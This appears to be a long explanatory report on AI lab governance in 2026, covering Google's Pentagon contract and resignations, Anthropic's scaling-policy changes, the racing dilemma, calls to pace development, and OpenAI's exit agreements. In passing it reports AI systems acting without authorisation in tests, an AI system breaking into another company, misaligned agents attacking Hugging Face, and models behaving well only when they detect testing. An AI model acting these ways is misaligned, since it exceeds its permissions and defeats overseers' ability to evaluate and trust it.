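Turner also accuses people outside Google of failing to act on their stated principles. In February he was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became news. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the association. Its interim director, Mark Nitzberg, announced a poll of members from the stage. The association neither held the poll nor issued a statement. Turner says Nitzberg gave several reasons, including that Anthropic had already made its position clear. Turner thought this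 a poor reason not to support the company.

Turner has publicly given his side, but the policy staff have not given theirs. He accepts that some legitimate complication may explain their silence. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google should then have walked away. An executive's staff might reasonably set aside an unsolicited contract written by a research scientist. His account of what managers told him is more damaging. He says that through March they assured him Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal, while he circulated a memo predicting, correctly, that it would.

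### Hassabis, Dean and the 2018 pledge

Turner argues that signatories of the pledge who were still at Google had three honest options. They could explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it and why, or quit.

Hassabis has defended staying on other grounds. He told his biographer that when he sold DeepMind, he had wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust. He later chose to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up. He also thought governance boards "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

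Turner answers that an executive at the table faces the same pressure, and also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and less public scrutiny. He observes that Hassabis's seat did not produce any binding limit in the Pentagon contract, though he allows that it may have averted something worse. He also acknowledges that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. The review process can therefore stop some work, at least when the military purpose is obvious in advance, but under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google may never learn what the purpose is.

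On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chairman, and Dean's departure became public the same day. Turner then edited his essay to say that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal.

Other explanations for Dean's departure are at least as plausible. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, an unlikely arrangement for a protest. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google was also months late with a model and losing researchers to competitors. Insiders quoted in Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) mentioned a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", but as one of several troubles. Dean's exit ended any conflict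 with his pledge, but it is weak evidence that the pledge caused him to leave.

### Resignations over military contracts

When Turner published his essay, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". Two more people resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "meaningful enough to deploy AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had spent three years at the lab, said she was ashamed to work at Google. Mint reports that she urged colleagues to "stay human" in an internal letter.

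According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, departing employees said the contracts went beyond what they had expected when they joined. They are claiming that they relied on Google's commitments, and the claim is strongest for anyone who joined before February 2025, when the company's AI Principles still excluded weapons. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI Principles, but this does not answer the complaint, because the company has removed the relevant prohibitions from them. The four named resignations are far fewer than the 600 signatures, but resigning is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

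OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the deal protected the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that Anthropic had insisted on, and that OpenAI kept full control of its safety systems, which Google did not. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Several OpenAI researchers signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, which let them defend a competitor's limits without directly attacking their employer's contract.

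### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it withdrew the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The dispute with the Pentagon gave Anthropic a reputation for having kept its word.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for any model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In a passage reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses firmer language, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic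 harm" without adequate protections.

| Version | Date | Main change to the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Promise kept; full testing at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard for the third level no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
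| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced by company plans and recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement added that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

The changes before version 3.0 left the central promise in place. Anthropic (2026) listed them in a public log, where it also admits to shortfalls during the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Version 3.0 went much further by separating the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

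Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. A single company might also be unable to put the highest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

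Anthropic's deeper argument is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than tying the company "to the mast".

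That image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. It suggests why people valued the old policy, since a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when the company most wants to continue.

### Whether Anthropic broke it

Two of the tests count heavily against Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent research organisation, treats the old promise as a real commitment, describing the company as having "committed to pause the development and deployment process" if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. People also relied on the promise. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's chief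 executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for responsible practices, though he did not name the scaling policy among them.

Anthropic does better on openness. It published its reasons with the new version and dropped the promise before it came due, writing that the situation in which careful companies fall behind "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he concluded that it had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make future trust harder, both between the labs and between labs and governments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic but was not there when it made the specific commitments, thinks they were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals.

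The main question is whether the reason for the promise still held. The promise was meant to stop Anthropic from building something too dangerous for its safeguards, and more capable models make that more likely. Anthropic replies that the world's total risk matters more than its own contribution, and that pausing alone might not lower the total. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. Anthropic says it recognised even then that the later safeguards would probably be beyond a single company, and hoped governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them, but they had not. A company that makes a promise while expecting help should say what it will do if the help never comes, and the headline promise included no such condition.

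Some binding commitments remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can show strong protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is roughly how Anthropic describes the present. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

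The gap already matters in practice. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Version 2 would have required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards before continuing if a model dramatically accelerated AI research. Under version 3.4, finding such a model triggers the company's own security, monitoring and reporting plans, and an external review.

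### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and was moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. The company may extend the delay in January if it is dissatisfied with progress. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

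Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it gave up a binding promise and then paused anyway, in the middle of a race. But the pause also weakens the company's case for dropping the promise, because it shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day. However, the company chose the length and conditions of the delay itself, and there is no published threshold by which outsiders can judge whether six weeks is enough.

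In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the old promise, but the sentence does not specify what evidence would change his mind. A more definite rule may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on the speed of research as well as on dangerous models.

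### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise never to release the most advanced models before its competitors did. Anthropic says little about this promise, and the written evidence for it is thin. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is a goal rather than a commitment.

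Some people who dealt with Amodei privately understood him to mean much more. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. After a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, the pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and he thought the first two versions of Claude fitted that policy. Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested early, reportedly had the same understanding. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the state of the art.

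Anthropic employees have answered that there was never an explicit commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time. They could well be right. Amodei may have described plans that his listeners took as a promise. But Moskovitz and Gwern formed the same belief separately, which makes careless listening a less likely explanation, and a chief executive has a particular duty not to mislead investors. Without a record of the conversations, the evidence supports a charge of leaving a false impression better than a charge of breaking a promise.

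Anthropic never announced a change of policy because, by its own account, it had no such policy to change. The original worry remains, and Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the lead is worth it because a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices. In a footnote he adds that a company can do this to some extent without leading, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites this to question why Anthropic needs to be in front at all.

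## The argument that racing makes even careful companies unsafe

The usual argument for keeping a careful company like Anthropic at the front of the AI race is that less careful ones would otherwise lead. In the autumn of 2026, two former Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, argued that this reasoning makes a careful company dangerous as well. They objected to the position Anthropic had put itself in, and did not accuse it of lying or hiding a defect. Their objection would stand even if everyone who worked there were honest and competent.

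### Why no company slows down alone

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in the summer of 2026. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. If the other lab races, a lab that slows loses customers, researchers and influence. If the other lab slows, the one that races takes the market. Each lab does better by racing in both cases, so both race, although both would be safer if they slowed together.

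The textbook version leaves out the fact that a lab racing into a catastrophe would suffer it along with everyone else. Racing therefore makes sense only if the lab's leaders think the catastrophe unlikely, or think it more likely if a competitor wins the race. Leaders who believe the latter can see racing as a duty. Coxon and Zarkesh both say that people at Anthropic believe it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

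Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher, but his job had been to make models more capable, so he had contributed to the race he was criticising.

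He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He said that executives and senior researchers use calmer words with the press, but that he had heard the same people admit their fear in private. He concluded that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly.

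Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes more of the thread, in which Coxon called joining the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that anyone who tried to "speedrun" alignment would need extraordinary confidence that no better course existed, and he urged other researchers to demand different conditions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he thought that slowing down might require formal agreements between the labs or a temporary ban on certain advances.

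In later statements he called Anthropic the more responsible of the two companies. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered its safety efforts genuine but thought no company could do the job alone. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he told Axios that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". That pressure, combined with models becoming harder to monitor, finally made him leave. Models now detect when they are being tested, he said, and if a model behaves well because it has detected the test, its developers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

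A company can act irresponsibly without having compromised safety if the irresponsible act is joining the race at all, however carefully it behaves afterward. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* read Coxon similarly, noting that he did not call the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. This position is coherent, but the charge is hard to test because Coxon could maintain it even if Anthropic showed that it had followed all its own rules.

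### The replies to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces his post, in which he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 per cent. CNN misreported the figure as under 10 per cent. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He soon added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was moving faster than Anthropic had expected.

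Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. In general, he said, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks said companies continue anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

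These replies matter because Coxon knew Anthropic only briefly. Two people who were in charge of safety work there confirmed that the fear was real, and Marks confirmed the motive Coxon had described. Neither agreed that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and both were still working there. Hubinger's 10 per cent reflects his own belief and has no published method behind it, so it is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

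An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This did not address Coxon's point, since he had not accused Anthropic of secrecy or of having weaker safeguards than its competitors. A second statement, the day after he resigned, came closer. It said the industry should adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace at which it releases powerful models, which concedes that one company cannot manage the problem alone. But Coxon was worried about how fast companies develop models, and a lab can keep training its next system while it holds back a release. Sam Altman did not address Coxon directly, according to Mint.

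Some critics told Axios that such warnings were hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the largest firms. Financial gain is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Axios also reported that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened over several months, but acknowledged that warnings this vague are impossible to validate. A column in Fortune (2026) complained that one more doomsday post, which had passed 150 million views by then, would leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Another Fortune article noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the message's reach.

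Mint also reports that on 10 September two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke publicly about the pace of development and asked for more openness about the risks, but it does not name them. The former Anthropic researcher could be Joe Benton, who left its safety team in late August, but this is an inference. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, but he is less likely to be the other researcher because his complaint was about military contracts.

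### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh knew Anthropic much better than Coxon did. He joined in October 2024 to train Claude to operate computers, later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers, and left around the end of August 2026. He spent the next three months having, by his account, hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) on 26 November and updated it on 1 December. He had left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

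1. Anthropic considers itself more trustworthy than its competitors.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead of them therefore looks altruistic.
3. Safety rules that might make it fall behind therefore tend to give way.
4. Distrust of competitors becomes self-serving, because Anthropic's speed is justified only if they are worse, and this distrust blocks the cooperation that could slow everyone down.

Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's opinion of itself is sincere. He thinks the company attracts altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. The opinion may also be correct. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when Google and OpenAI signed contracts, and Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and one of the other two companies, thought Anthropic was the more responsible. Zarkesh has weaker grounds for doubting the opinion. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May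 Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that his conversations persuaded him he had been "far too cynical" about Altman. But his change of mind is not evidence about Altman's conduct, and several of Altman's former colleagues have testified under oath that they could not rely on what he told them.

Amodei makes the best case for a careful company at the frontier, and he denies that it amounts to getting there first. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves well gets others to follow. It publishes its safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this works, Anthropic lowers the risk from everyone's models as well as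 its own.

Zarkesh agrees with much of this. He credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, helping politicians with regulation and raising awareness of the risks. But he disputes the net effect. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it has helped Chinese developers through distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

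The net effect of a careful lab joining the race is hard to judge. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless lab reaches superintelligence first and 10 per cent if a careful lab does. The risk is 20 per cent if the careful lab stays out, and 15 per cent if it joins and has an even chance of winning. But if its presence also hurries everyone, leaving less time for safety work and raising both chances of catastrophe by 6 points, the overall risk is 21 per cent. The world would then be slightly safer without the careful lab, even though that lab is still much safer than its rival.

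The argument depends on how much Anthropic speeds up other companies, which nobody has measured. Zarkesh asserts that the effect is large. Amodei admits some effect but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. Some of the acceleration would have happened without Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to compete with each other before Anthropic was a serious rival, and Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's and Google's models instead of Anthropic's.

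Zarkesh cites several examples of safety rules giving way at Anthropic. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also withdrew its promise to pause. Another example is zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges. Anthropic decided to end it but then reversed the decision, and Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. He writes that he was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

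The best evidence that Anthropic sometimes meets this high standard is in Zarkesh's own letter. He thinks the company deserves a great deal of credit for "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying the training of its next model and moving many researchers to safety work. Amodei announced the delay four days after the letter first appeared, so Zarkesh probably added that credit when he updated it. A weaker version of his claim still holds. Competition makes caution harder at Anthropic and has decided some questions there, but it does not decide all of them.

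**Distrust that serves the company.** Zarkesh argues in his letter that the better Anthropic thinks of its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds, so the company has a reason to keep distrusting them. He believes that individuals feel a similar pressure, because people whose identity rests on doing good don't want to learn that their work was harmful. He found it unsettling to consider that his own work might have been harmful, and he recognised how much wishful thinking had shaped his reasoning only after he left.

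His example of the damage concerns OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The labs guard these figures closely because they show how fast each company is improving. A shared limit on the pace of development needs a common measure of this kind. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", made with no assurance that competitors would do the same. According to EconoTimes, he criticised Amodei for mentioning it dismissively and argued that a company cannot easily lead people by example once it has alienated them.

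One weakness of this argument is that a motive for believing something does not make the belief false. Anthropic may gain from thinking that OpenAI is careless, but an OpenAI system did break into another company in the summer of 2026. People who resign also have a motive to believe that resigning was right. Anthropic's lack of enthusiasm for perplexity is not necessarily self-serving either. Zarkesh himself points out that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits OpenAI's competitive position. He adds that perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since later training and safeguards change how it behaves.

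Anthropic has also done more to seek cooperation than a reader of the letter might think. In July 2026 it signed the same call for joint action as OpenAI, and in his own plan, Amodei asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. To address mistrust, he proposes verification by outside evaluators who can see inside each company. Zarkesh replies, probably correctly, that evaluators will still face ambiguities and that each lab will have to trust the others to respect the spirit of an agreement. Zarkesh's view of Anthropic would become much more convincing if the company rejected a workable agreement mainly to keep its lead, and much less convincing if it accepted one.

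Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to improve the course of AI, provided its people question some of the beliefs that got it there. He does not ask his former colleagues to close the company or leave it.

### What the companies had done before Coxon's post

By the time Coxon resigned, the companies had been talking about slowing down for three months. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reports. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for international coordination later that month, according to Gizmodo.

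On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. They warned that AI research done by AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

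The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of them were anonymous. A day later there were 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August, and CNN reported nearly 1,400 in September.

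A much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at the other companies. The figures below come from a count on the evening of 28 July that thezvi reprints. The staff numbers are from LinkedIn and include salespeople and others as well as researchers.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

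The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, went further than the letter did. He compared an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down".

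Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it downplayed the risks. He argued that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter is strong evidence that people across the industry see the dilemma Coxon later described, but weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices to escape it, since signatories gave up nothing and could go back to work at full speed.

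Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. He also said he had paused some model training after the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

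Less than two weeks later, Anthropic also paused some training after finding that Claude had acted without authorisation in tests. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could return. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also set pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, published his post a week after that report, but his account of a company racing ahead doesn't mention that Anthropic had moved some researchers in his own field to this work.

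OpenAI's other work supports him, since it suggests that a company can pause one project and still speed up overall. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, Nolan reports. Experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in the middle of that month, when part of the work on Astra was on hold, according to Fortune (2026).

Some people in the industry credited the July letter with the pauses. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, the pen name of an OpenAI researcher who had signed it, as asking, "Pacing the frontier success story?" He also said he hoped that next time the labs would act before they had lost control of anything. That remark suggests a simpler cause, since both companies were reacting to their own models' break-ins, which would have put pressure on them even without the letter.

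On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*. He expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that he believed "broader interventions are required". A few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

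### What the companies did afterwards

In the same week as Coxon's post, Altman told a company meeting that OpenAI might consider slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs, though some might refuse. Mint, which cites Bloomberg's sources, does not say whether the meeting came before or after the post.

Four days after the post, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He said he was convinced by two things: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do once they were more capable. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but he argued that an extra year or two of alignment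 work could now greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators this access. The other two steps depended on other companies and governments, and some agreements between competitors would need government help because they are legally difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

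Nothing on the public record shows that Coxon caused any of this. Amodei gave two reasons, both older than the post, and Coxon was not among them. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI's discussions were already under way. Coxon may have affected how the public received the essay. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon had helped bring fears about AI safety into the mainstream, so Amodei could expect a sympathetic audience. That is plausible, but it concerns only the essay's timing.

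Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei's proposal, and Altman said that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Their refusal seriously weakens Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic's attitude is the obstacle, since even complete trust between the American labs would not bring in either government. There has been some progress since then, as Amodei's November essay mentions a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encourages companies to take steps similar to his.

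OpenAI stopped the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If that account is right, it is one of the clearer cases of current employees slowing a product.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his estimate, a careful American lab that stopped for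 a year could lose its entire lead over China, but the alignment work he described in September might take a year or two.

Amodei therefore wants Congress to make pacing compulsory. WPXI quotes his proposal that regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a rule would change the prisoner's dilemma for the companies it covered, because a lab that slowed down would know that its American competitors had to do the same.

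## Exit agreements, equity and the right to speak

Shaya Zarkesh could publish his letter about Anthropic without risking any shares he had already earned there. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 had good reason to think they could lose their shares for criticizing the company, because it had told them so in writing. The public learned of this largely because one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

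### Secrets and criticism

A researcher bound only by a non-disclosure agreement may still call the company reckless, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids this. Companies often have good reason to keep the secrets that non-disclosure agreements protect, while a ban on criticism mainly protects their reputation.

Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements can be hard to separate in practice. In May 2024, users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about them under a post by simeon_c. One user had signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and found them reasonable, but thought secret non-disparagement agreements were far worse because others may take a signer's silence for approval. Another replied that former full-time staff seemed so unsure what their agreements covered that they shared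 almost nothing about OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, uncovered most of what the public knows about OpenAI's exit agreements. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described them on 17 May. Five days later, Vox published her second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

1. An employee left, owning vested units, which were OpenAI's form of shares.
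2. OpenAI sent a letter stating that the person had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep those units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after only seven days.
3. The papers included a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, and anyone who signed them could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
4. OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one person asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
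5. When one former employee still refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. It wrote that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers.

Private companies arrange tender offers so that shareholders, who may have no other practical way to sell, can sell their shares. By excluding someone from these sales, OpenAI could therefore make that person's units nearly worthless to them for years without taking the units away.

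Employers often ask departing staff to give up legal claims, and normally pay them extra for doing so. OpenAI offered its departing staff only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective, because signers could not warn colleagues, and outsiders who noticed that few former staff criticised OpenAI could not know why. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) dates the practice to 2017 at the latest. More than 500 people may have signed, according to an estimate repeated in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

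### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo did not sign the exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up would probably have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, meaning $85 of equity for every $15 the family had otherwise.

Press estimates of the sum range from $1.7 million to $2 million, the figure in TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. Both figures may come from the same calculation, since 85 per cent of $2 million is $1.7 million.

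He said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". His refusal left him free to state his opinions, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing OpenAI's secrets.

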